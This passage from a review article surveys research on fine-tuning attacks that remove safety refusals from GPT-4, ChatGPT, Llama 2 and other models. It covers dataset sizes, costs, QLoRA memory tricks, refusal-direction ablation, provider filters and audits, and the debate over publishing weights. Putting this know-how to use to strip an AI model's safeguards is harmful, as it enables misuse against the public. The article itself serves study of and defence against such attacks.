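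The attack probably needed far fewer than 340 examples. In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues trained GPT-4 on random portions of the data and found that even a tenth of it, about 30 examples, produced a harmful-answer rate close to 100%. The model trained on that tenth gave more answers that mixed help with discouragement, but the headline rate doesn't reflect this difference because it includes mixed answers as harmful.

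### An open model wrote the training answers

GPT-4 refused to write the harmful answers, so Zhan and colleagues generated them with an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. This connects the two lines of research, because once someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, its output can be used to fine-tune a closed one. The closed model's owner has no control over how that data is produced. An uncensored model helps the attacker but isn't required, since Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from a public dataset.

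Copying a weaker model's answers could have made GPT-4 a weaker model. Zhan and colleagues checked for this with five ordinary benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4: before | GPT-4: after | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (informativeness only) | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 53.3% | 51.4% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 82.0% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
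| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37% | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 85.1% | 82.1% | 54.9% | 55.2% |

GPT-4 lost between 0.7 and 3 points on four of the tests and stayed well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on all four. The gain on TruthfulQA means little, because informativeness measures whether an answer contains information, not whether it is true, and a model that has stopped refusing will naturally score well. The GSM8K scores look implausibly low for both models, which suggests that the test format lowered them, but the comparison before and after training is still useful. The attacker gets a model with nearly all of GPT-4's ability and very few of its refusals, a better combination than the uncensored Llama model provides.

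Zhan and colleagues put the cost of repeating their work at under $245. Most of that is labour. Writing the prompts accounts for $135, and generating and filtering the answers brings the subtotal to $180. Training GPT-4 adds about $63, but this is a guess. OpenAI had not published a price, so the team multiplied the GPT-3.5 Turbo cost by 30.

The paper gives the GPT-3.5 Turbo price as $0.080 per 1,000 tokens, which must be a misprint for the $0.008 that OpenAI charged. Three passes through 87,743 tokens at the lower price cost $2.11, almost exactly the $2.10 that Zhan and colleagues report. The overall estimate is, if anything, too high, because it includes the cost of writing 520 prompts that anyone could download. Training on 30 examples instead of 340 would also cut the GPT-4 bill to about $6.

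### "Unalignment" of ChatGPT and open models

A month earlier, in *Language Model Unalignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) ran the same kind of attack on ChatGPT and six open-weight models. For ChatGPT, they used the 0613 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same version Qi and colleagues attacked. The open-weight models were two sizes of Llama 2-Chat and four versions of Vicuna, a chat model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers.

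Their full training set had 1,960 harmful questions with detailed answers from Vicuna, again an open model. They trained the open models on the whole set for one epoch. They trained ChatGPT on only the first 100 examples for OpenAI's default of three epochs, which cost less than $2.

The test used 500 instructions from AdvBench and 200 questions from a second public set, DangerousQA. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers graded by hand any answer that GPT-4 refused to assess. They report the share of harmful answers across all 700 questions:

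| Model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 100 | 2.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 1,960 | 0.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 1,960 | 0.3% | 93.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.3 | 1,960 | 7.0% | 90.7% |
| Vicuna 13B, version 1.3 | 1,960 | 4.4% | 92.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | 1,960 | 9.0% | 92.2% |
| Vicuna 13B, version 1.5 | 1,960 | 6.0% | 86.1% |

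The average for the six open models is 91.4%. ChatGPT's figure is lower, but it was fine-tuned on about a twentieth as many examples, so the difference doesn't show that the closed model was more resistant. Bhardwaj and Poria write that ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning was under 1%, but they counted 19 harmful answers out of 700, which is 2.7%.

They present the method as a way of testing safety training and compare it with attacks that use only prompts. On the 200 DangerousQA questions, ChatGPT gave harmful answers 72.8% of the time with their best earlier prompt and 83% after fine-tuning. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuning raised the rate from 48% to 84.5%. Developing the prompt attacks on ChatGPT had taken nearly a year, whereas the fine-tuning attack took days once OpenAI allowed customers to train the model.

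A good test should reveal what is already in a model without adding anything, and Bhardwaj and Poria argue that theirs comes close. After training, the open models' average scores barely changed on two ordinary benchmarks and fell by about two points on a third. Fewer than 2% of the harmful test questions closely resembled a training question. These results support the view that the training released abilities the models already had.

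Bhardwaj and Poria's evidence on bias is weaker. They wrote 101 questions to draw out political, racial, gender and religious preferences, and ChatGPT's biased answers rose from 12 to 57 after fine-tuning. They interpret these answers as revealing hidden biases. But many of the questions push the model to choose between people or groups when the sensible response is to decline. A model that has just learned never to decline will choose something, and its choice need not reflect a settled preference. Biased answers became less common in both version 1.5 Vicuna models, which Bhardwaj and Poria attribute to those models never having had safety training on bias.

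### OpenAI's filters after the disclosures

Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which added protections. When they repeated the attack, OpenAI was filtering out some harmful prompts. This made the attack harder, but their own training examples still passed the filter.

OpenAI soon closed that gap by blocking Zhan and colleagues' dataset and other openly harmful data for GPT-4. In December, however, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary data could still weaken the model's refusals. A better data filter would not solve this, because ordinary data contain nothing for it to find, so the provider has to test the fine-tuned model.

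### Commercial fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI now runs such a test on every finished model, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. The test covers 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. It then tells the customer which categories caused the problem. The guide also sets a minimum of 10 training examples, the same number used in the smallest attack in Qi and colleagues' study.

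Customers have more control over training than they did in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference, they can now set the batch size and scale the learning rate as well as choose the number of epochs. In Qi and colleagues' tests, both of the added settings affected how badly fine-tuning on ordinary data damaged Llama 2's refusals.

OpenAI has also added two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies the grader that scores the model's own answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes the same 13-category test for the resulting models.

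But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work only as long as the base models do, and OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

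OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models used in the 2023 experiments. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat those attacks through OpenAI's service.

Microsoft says its Foundry service will run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's own cut-off. In May 2026, Microsoft also offered fine-tuning for smaller GPT-4.1 models and the reasoning model o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview. The same service supports open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 2. A customer who fine-tunes Llama 2 there uses an open-weight model under a commercial provider's rules, a case that the 2023 contrast between downloaded weights and closed APIs leaves out.

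Microsoft described two checks on fine-tuning jobs in March 2025. It first screens the training data and stops the job if it detects harmful content. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content before making the model available. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* reference lists batch size, learning-rate multiplier and epochs, the same three basic settings as OpenAI's.

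Other companies sell fine-tuning of open-weight models with much finer control. Nebius, a cloud provider, lets customers set the learning rate directly, switch LoRA on or off, and adjust options such as weight decay, which limits how large the weights grow. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes an attacker who uses a fine-tuning service as able only to upload data and observe the output. That was nearly true of OpenAI's customers in 2023, but it understates what customers of these newer services can do.

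*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Google have also offered fine-tuning. It tests a more thorough check, in which an AI agent audits each fine-tuning job and decides whether the customer is trying to remove the model's safeguards. The best version caught 56.2% of harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, and it detected some attacks that passed both data screening and ordinary safety tests. It had trouble with subtle damage from benign fine-tuning.

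Even a 1% false positive rate is a problem when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 jobs are malicious. The agent would catch about 56 of them but also flag 999 harmless jobs. A provider that cancelled every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

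## Shadow alignment of eight open-weight models

Filters and audits only help when a provider runs the training. In October 2023, Yang and colleagues studied the case where an attacker downloads a model and trains it privately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and every model then gave harmful answers to at least 98% of the test questions. They called the attack shadow alignment because they think a shadow of harmful behaviour remains beneath a model's safety training.

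### An attacker who needs a capable model

The attacker in this threat model holds the weights and chooses every training setting. The developer can act only before release.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants the model to stay capable. They argue that malware takes programming skill, weapons take specialist knowledge, and convincing fake news takes some grasp of history and culture. A successful attack therefore has to remove the model's refusals while preserving its general ability, and they measured both.

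This requirement also explains why they attacked chat models. Base models have no refusals to remove but follow instructions poorly. A chat model already has the developer's instruction training, so an attacker only has to undo the safety training.

### Ten categories for training, three for testing

Yang and colleagues used language models to write both the questions and the answers, because they wanted to show how little an attacker would have to spend. The pool has 11,692 different questions in 13 categories from OpenAI's list of forbidden uses, with two answers to each. They drew training sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 question-answer pairs from it and checked the set of 100 by hand.

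The test used 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three categories that never appeared in training. This is a harder test than Zhan and colleagues' main one, which drew its prompts from the same pool as the training prompts. The categories still overlap somewhat; for example, fraud was a training category and is also illegal.

Some of the training data was mild. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, reused the 100 pairs and counted ten from each of the other ten categories. These include legal opinions, health advice and government decisions, which Qi and colleagues left out of their own test. When Gong and colleagues ran the training questions through an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, a classifier marked 45% of the answers as unsafe, compared with 2% for a different set of 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning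 may therefore have had little refusal to remove for nearly half of the shadow alignment pairs, and the attack probably needed fewer than 100 openly harmful examples.

### About 25 updates

Yang and colleagues used full fine-tuning on all eight models, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, half the rate in Meta's official recipe. They trained the 7-billion-parameter models for 25 epochs and the 13-billion-parameter models for 15. All 100 examples fit into one batch, so each epoch produces a single update:

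25 epochs × 1 batch per epoch = 25 updates.

The larger models received only 15. Qi and colleagues used 50 for the same number of examples.

This arithmetic conflicts with an appendix in which Yang and colleagues write that the training loss settles within 100 to 200 steps, far more than a run of 25. They may have used a smaller batch than they report. A batch of 16, for example, would take seven steps to get through 100 examples, giving 175 steps for the smaller models and 105 for the larger ones. That is only a guess, but the exact number hardly changes the practical conclusion, because the attack took at most one GPU-hour.

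### Violation rates before and after

The main measure is the violation rate, the share of test questions that a model answers when it should refuse. Yang and colleagues sorted the answers with simple rules and then checked the remainder by hand, because models sometimes opened with a refusal and then complied.

| Model | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Meta | 0.0% | 98.5% |
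| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Meta | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | 25.5% | 99.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B Chat | Baichuan | 18.0% | 98.0% |
| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | Baichuan | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| InternLM 7B Chat | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 14.0% | 99.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | LMSYS | 18.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | 8.0% | 98.5% |

The models' scores differed a lot before the attack but were nearly identical after it. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so the best and worst results after training are only three questions apart. Because these scores are all so close to 100%, the table can't show whether a model's size or its developer's approach to safety gave any protection.

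Yang and colleagues also list how much safety data went into each model, from 70,000 examples for InternLM to 200,000 for Baichuan 2, and more data made no visible difference. But their figure of 125,000 for Vicuna isn't a count of safety examples. LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5*, the model's information page, describes about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so half of the eight models share a Llama 2 base. The study covers four families of base model, which is still a good range, but narrower than "eight models from five organisations" suggests.

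Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on datasets of different sizes to see how much data the attack needed. The middle column below is based on an assumed 15 epochs and batches of 128 for every dataset.

| Training pairs | Updates implied | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 50 | 15 | 93.0% |
| 100 | 15 | 99.5% |
| 500 | 60 | 100.0% |
| 2,000 | 240 | 100.0% |

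If those settings are right, the sets of 50 and 100 pairs produced the same number of updates, so the extra examples alone explain the rise from 93.0% to 99.5%. Qi and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of more examples from that of more updates. But almost all of the damage had already happened at 50 pairs, the smallest set Yang and colleagues tried, so refusals must begin to fail with fewer pairs than that.

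Two annotators also rated the attacked 13-billion-parameter model's answers for harm. They judged 76% extremely harmful, 18% very harmful, 4% moderately harmful and 2% slightly harmful. The 76% is close to Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate of 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which also counts only the worst grade. The two teams used different questions and graders, but the similarity suggests that their headline figures of 99.5% and 80.0% differ mainly because they set different thresholds for counting an answer as harmful.

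Gong and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on the same 100 pairs. They tested it on 50 questions from another benchmark and judged the answers with a classifier. Harmful answers rose from 2% to about 61% with full fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. Training on the other set of 100 harmful examples, which Llama 2 had almost always refused, raised the rate to about 87%. An independent team therefore confirmed that the attack works, but the near-perfect violation rates seem to depend on Yang and colleagues' test.

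Their automatic measures of harm are less useful. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for hateful language, the toxicity of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat increased 30-fold. But Llama 2-Chat models start very close to zero on this benchmark, so the resulting rate may still be low.

In another experiment, they kept the training set at 100 examples but spread them over more categories. The average harmfulness score rose from 0.0138 with two categories to 0.0153 with ten, on what appears to be the 0-to-1 scale of OpenAI's moderation tool. Qi and colleagues found that this tool misses most harmful answers from a fine-tuned model, so this small increase is weak evidence that variety matters.

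### General ability after the attack

Yang and colleagues ran all eight models through six standard benchmarks. The averages across the models barely moved:

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual knowledge in 57 subjects | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| GSM | School mathematics | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 38.7 | 40.4 |
| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 languages | 21.3 | 21.1 |
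| BoolQ | Reading comprehension | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| PIQA | Common sense | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Mathematics suffered most consistently, with lower scores for seven of the eight models, but the average drop was only 1.3 points.

Individual models changed more than these averages suggest. The 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2 gained 7.9 points on reasoning and lost 6.3 on common sense, while Falcon lost 6.4 on reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have restricted some abilities, which the attack then restored. That could explain the gains for Baichuan 2 and InternLM, but not Falcon's loss. Fine-tuning can also change how a model formats its answers, which alone can raise or lower scores on some benchmarks.

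The researchers also tested ordinary conversation, using 780 prompts from four public collections. Ratings from GPT-4 and from an automatic model of human preferences showed no obvious difference between the original and attacked models. More training made the models' answers more harmful but lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true.

These results meet the requirement that the attacked model stay capable, at least compared with the original, but they don't show that it is capable enough for the crimes Yang and colleagues describe. The attacked 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 54.5% on MMLU, far below the 81.3% that Zhan and colleagues measured for GPT-4 after their attack. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can write working malware or plan a convincing disinformation campaign.

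### Longer conversations, Chinese and French

Every training example was a single question and answer in English. To find out whether the effect lasted beyond one exchange, two annotators continued conversations on 30 test questions that the model had already answered unsafely. In 28 of them, the model's second answer was also unsafe. The rate fell slightly in the third and fourth exchanges but stayed high. Yang and colleagues think the attacked model keeps the original's conversational skills, which seems right. Because every conversation began with a successful attack, the experiment shows that compliance persists but does not measure how often a longer conversation would turn harmful.

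They also put the 200 test questions through Google Translate and tested two of the 13-billion-parameter models in Chinese and French:

| Model | Chinese: before | Chinese: after | French: before | French: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 19.5% | 98.5% | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | 7.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% | 97.0% |

The English-only attack carried over to other languages. Before the attack, Llama 2-Chat refused every question in English but answered almost a fifth of them in translation. Touvron and colleagues report that 89.7% of Llama 2's original training data was English, 0.16% French and 0.13% Chinese. Meta's safety training therefore seems to have transferred less completely to other languages than the attack did. Baichuan 2, from a Chinese company, was most cautious in Chinese, and the attack was least effective in that language.

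However, a poor answer in Chinese could still count as a violation, because Yang and colleagues measured whether the models complied. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so its answers may have been poor. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the attack transfers between languages and leave that to later work.

### Do the abilities survive safety training?

Yang and colleagues believe that the models had the harmful abilities before fine-tuning. The best evidence for this comes from testing them on categories that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. A model can't learn to write malware from 100 examples that don't cover malware, so whatever it knows about the subject must come from earlier training. Meta's decision not to filter Llama 2's original training data makes such knowledge more likely.

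This argument does not rule out that the attack taught the models to sound helpful on subjects they know little about. The annotators rated how harmful an answer was, not whether its instructions would work. One could test this by training a model on text with no dangerous material, fine-tuning it on the same 100 pairs, and comparing its answers with Llama 2's, but Yang and colleagues did not.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for the answer inside the models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), they trained small networks on artificial tasks so that they could follow what happened to each ability. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a minimal change, which they call a wrapper, that made the ability seem to have gone. A few more steps of training on a related task brought it back. They found support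 for this in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, but these models are much simpler than Llama 2.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) reports that Wei and colleagues studied larger chat models and found that disabling 1% of the neurons most important for safety could completely restore a model's willingness to follow harmful instructions. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) gives the figure from the same work as 3% of targeted parameters. Either way, the refusals depended on a very small part of the network. Fine-tuning still removed the refusals when Wei and colleagues kept those neurons fixed.

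Researchers disagree about the exact mechanism. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, an older and much smaller model, after it had been trained to be less toxic. They found that the components producing toxic text were still there and the model had only learned to avoid activating them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* calls this explanation incomplete but agrees that safety training works through small, targeted changes and leaves most earlier abilities intact.

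The evidence is strong enough to accept that ordinary safety training mostly hides abilities rather than removing them. Harmful fine-tuning may do much the same to refusals. *Safety at One Shot* reports that training on a single safe example fully restored the safety of harmfully fine-tuned models, regardless of their size or the number of harmful examples they were trained on. A company that runs a fine-tuning API could therefore repair a customer's model with very little training.

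### Larger models, LoRA and mixed data

Yang and colleagues did not test any model above 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware. Lermen and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat later the same month. Greater size doesn't seem to protect models in general. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a later study which found that harmful fine-tuning can do more damage to large models.

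"Shadow Alignment" did not test LoRA. Gong and colleagues later used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on the same 100 pairs, and its rate of harmful answers rose to about 75%, higher than with full fine-tuning.

A more important limit for later research is that all of the training pairs came from forbidden categories, with no ordinary data mixed in. In later terminology, the harmful ratio was always 1, even if some of the questions were mild. This is realistic for open weights, because an attacker with private hardware has no reason to dilute the data. But the experiment can't show how well the attack would work if harmful examples made up only a small part of a customer's file, or whether benign fine-tuning causes damage by itself.

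Yang and colleagues initially tested only open-weight models, but for an ICLR workshop in 2024 they added ChatGPT-3.5, bringing the total to nine models from six organisations. They also changed the final appeal in their abstract from protecting open-source models to protecting aligned models in general.

### Three proposals for safer open release

Despite these results, Yang and colleagues support publishing model weights. They say open models spare smaller developers the enormous cost of building their own, and they hope that publishing the attack will lead to defences before criminals exploit it in secret. They make three proposals but tested none of them.

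The first is to filter harmful text out of the original training data. If safety training only hides what a model knows, it makes sense to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. Meta chose to filter less because Touvron and colleagues observed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. Filtering could therefore make a model harder to misuse after an attack but increase the number of examples needed to align it before release.

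Removing harmful knowledge from a trained model has worked badly so far. Gong and colleagues applied three removal methods to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and then fine-tuned it on ten harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to between 85% and 95% of their test questions, compared with about 91% without the methods.

Yang and colleagues also propose adversarial training, in which the developer prepares a model for attacks before release, but they don't say how this would work against someone who can change every weight. Their last proposal is a self-destructing model, an idea that Henderson and colleagues had tried only on a very small classifier. A self-destructing model would suit open release best because it needs no supervision once the weights are public.

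## Removing Llama 2's refusals with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware for larger models. Later in October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the refusals from the largest Llama 2-Chat with one GPU and less than $200, as they reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The same month, the three worked with Gade on *BadLlama*, which did this to the 13-billion-parameter version without LoRA, also for less than $200. Both teams used their results to question whether Meta should have published the weights.

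### Fitting 70 billion parameters on one GPU

A model's weights normally take two bytes each, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes of memory before training starts. Full fine-tuning needs several times more. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) cites more than 780 gigabytes for a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, or 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 840 gigabytes. The large data-centre GPUs of 2023 held 80 gigabytes each, so an attacker would have needed at least eleven.

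Quantization shrinks the weights by storing each one less precisely. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and fills one byte, while a 4-bit weight can take 16 values and fills half a byte. The 70 billion weights therefore fill 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Lermen and colleagues used 8-bit weights and put the total requirement at 70 to 80 gigabytes, compared with at least 35 for 4-bit weights.

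Quantization alone would make ordinary training impossible. Suppose a model's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the 256 permitted values are evenly spaced, about 0.004 apart. If a training step moves a weight by 0.00005, the weight rounds back to its original value and the model learns nothing. LoRA avoids this by training only the small added matrices, which can stay at higher precision. LoRA without quantization would still leave 140 gigabytes of frozen weights to load, so an attacker with a single GPU needs both, a combination called QLoRA.

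The added matrices, together called an adapter, are also easy to share, so thousands of people can use the result of one person's training. Lermen and colleagues compare adapters to plug-ins because anyone who has the original model can download one and attach it. The adapters in Volkov's later experiments were smaller than 100 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a full 70-billion-parameter model.

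### RefusalBench and the trouble with AdvBench

Both teams first tested their models on AdvBench, as several other groups did that autumn. Gade and colleagues found it repetitive and narrow. Twenty-four of the prompts were slight variations on one request about bombs, and none covered biological weapons or other large-scale harms. The repetition is also a problem for Zhan and colleagues' GPT-4 study, because a random split of AdvBench can put near-copies of a request in both the training set and the test set.

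The teams built a replacement called RefusalBench, which covers seven kinds of misuse: weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illicit activities and misinformation. They wrote seed prompts by hand and had GPT-4 produce about ten similar prompts from each, for a total of 783. This gives better coverage, but some of the prompts are also repetitive. They come from only about 80 distinct ideas, so percentages on RefusalBench are less precise than the number of prompts suggests.

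The original 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused 744 of the 783 prompts (95%), while the altered model refused five. Lermen and colleagues searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. For the altered model, they also had a person read every answer and add any refusals the search had missed. In an earlier count using phrases alone, they found 618 refusals for the original model and three for the altered one. Phrase matching can be unreliable, as Qi and colleagues also found, but no plausible correction would eliminate such a large difference between the models.

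The training data did not cover an eighth category, copyright. Including its 103 prompts raised the altered model's refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies that it refused about 12 of them. The training therefore carried over to a kind of request it had not covered, though less completely. The method also worked on the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models and on Mixtral, a chat model from the French company Mistral.

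The original Llama 2-Chat models' refusals were not especially robust either. When Lermen and colleagues added a simple prompt trick to the AdvBench prompts, these models refused only 35% to 55% of the time, while the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions refused none of them.

### BadLlama against an "uncensored" rival

Gade and colleagues compared their model with WizardLM-uncensored, then the highest-ranked "uncensored" derivative of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Hugging Face. They also let each model try a prompt more than once, as a real user could. These are the refusal rates on AdvBench:

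| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

BadLlama refused 11 of the 520 prompts on the first attempt, two after the second, and none after the third. Repeated attempts barely reduced the original Llama 2 model's refusals.

For RefusalBench, the team hired three contractors to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The contractors saw the answers in random order and didn't know which model had written them. They disagreed in 3% of cases, which the researchers settled themselves. BadLlama followed about 99.5% of the instructions in most categories, but 90% for hate speech. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60% to 80%.

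A model can also avoid refusing by answering an easier question than the one asked. To catch this, one evaluator rated each answer as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. WizardLM-uncensored averaged about moderately helpful, and BadLlama averaged between moderately and very helpful. These ratings are more informative than a refusal rate, but they rest on one person's judgement, and nobody tested whether the answers would work.

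The altered models in both studies largely kept their general abilities. The altered 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 on MMLU, against 0.62 for the original. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 0.83 against 0.82. Differences of 0.01 are probably noise. BadLlama did slightly worse than the original on most of eight benchmarks.

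Volkov later described BadLlama as a QLoRA model that took tens of hours to train, which conflicts with the original paper. The confusion probably arose because the team had made 13-billion-parameter versions with both QLoRA and full fine-tuning.

According to Volkov, the BadLlama training set had about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs, and the set for the revised 70-billion-parameter study had about 5,000 better ones. Yang and colleagues had needed only 100, so the two larger sets provide little evidence about the minimum amount of data required. The studies that used them showed that neither model size nor cost prevented the removal of refusals.

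### The case against publishing weights

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer filter the model's traffic. Gade and colleagues argue that this leaves safety training as the only safeguard, and an attacker can remove it for under $200. Lermen and colleagues stress that release is also permanent. A safeguard on published weights therefore has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

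They worry about fine-tuning in particular because it costs far less than training a model. Meta used 368,640 GPU-hours to train the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. At $1.50 an hour, the rate Gade and colleagues assume, that comes to $552,960, more than 2,700 times the $200 cost of removing the refusals. Many people who could never build such a model can therefore afford to alter one. The same gap also makes open weights useful to a hospital or a small company, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that cheap fine-tuning helps people build useful systems as well as malicious ones.

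A developer can also filter the original training data, as Yang and colleagues proposed, so safety training is not the only safeguard left. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering one of the most durable defences available. Lermen and colleagues had already considered it and thought it would help somewhat, but not where the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. That seems right, because a model that understands software security well enough to fix a flaw also knows a good deal about exploiting it.

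Models that rarely refused, such as WizardLM-uncensored, were already on Hugging Face, and Meta had published the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training to remove. BadLlama was more helpful than WizardLM-uncensored in the paper's own comparison, but the difference was hardly a new threat. These alternatives weaken any claim that removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals made the world much more dangerous, but not the argument about releasing weights, because people had built the uncensored models from published weights too.

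Nobody knew how much harm these models enabled. Gade and colleagues thought Llama 2 could probably already cause harm at scale, mostly through deception, harassment and disinformation, but said the severity was unknown. In their revised paper, Lermen and colleagues described the misuse risks of current models as limited and put more weight on those of future models. Neither team measured real misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated attackers.

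The benefits of releasing weights are easier to identify than this uncertain harm. Lermen and colleagues concede that some research on how models work requires access to their weights. Tse and colleagues also list independent checks on developers' claims, use on machines that must keep data private, adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, and less concentration of power in a few firms. The balance between benefit and harm depends on the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ substantially in capability and risk, so a single rule for all of them would make little sense. A small model that can barely write a convincing email raises few of these worries, even if it never refuses a request.

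### A dispute over publishing the results

Both teams withheld their altered weights, training data and exact methods, but some readers still thought the teams had revealed too much. When Lermen announced the 70-billion-parameter results on an online forum, one commenter said they had found the same weakness but kept quiet because they thought it was wrong to publicise a safety problem without a solution. Another said their team planned to show politicians similar results privately and ask for legislation.

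Lermen replied that somebody first had to show clearly that LoRA could undo safety training. Describing the idea, the cost and the results would show this without detailed instructions. Secrecy would have achieved little by then, since Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues had published their attacks weeks earlier.

One commenter raised an objection that was harder to answer, asking what an attacker gained from fine-tuning when they could often get the same help from an ordinary chatbot by giving a plausible cover story. Lermen thought cover stories would fail for requests such as threats of violence, and that better models would detect them. Another critic said that search engines were an easier source of dangerous information. Refusal rates can't settle this dispute, which would require comparing what people can achieve with an altered model, an unaltered one and a search engine.

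### Badllama 3 and the falling price

By July 2024 the cost had fallen to a few dollars or less. Volkov, a researcher at Palisade Research, where two of the earlier papers' authors also worked, removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models using optimised QLoRA on one GPU. This took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's refusals could also be removed in half an hour on a free online service.

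Newer techniques brought the times down to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. One of them, called refusal ablation, needs no training. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a direction associated with refusing, and edits the weights to cancel it. Volkov writes that the newer techniques are three to five times faster. That fits the smaller model, but the headline times for the larger one imply a reduction of only a third.

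Multiple-choice scores hardly changed, and success rates on HarmBench, a newer set of 510 harmful prompts, were similar to those of the best prompt-based attacks. Volkov cautions that these rates count attempts to answer, so a model producing gibberish could score well. The harmful answers looked reasonable on informal inspection, but that is weak evidence compared with the human grading in *BadLlama*.

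The follow-up work also shows why it matters that released weights cannot be recalled. An attack that took tens of hours in 2023 took minutes less than a year later. Anyone assessing in July 2023 how easily Llama 2 could be attacked would have had to guess at methods that did not yet exist.

### The safety gap

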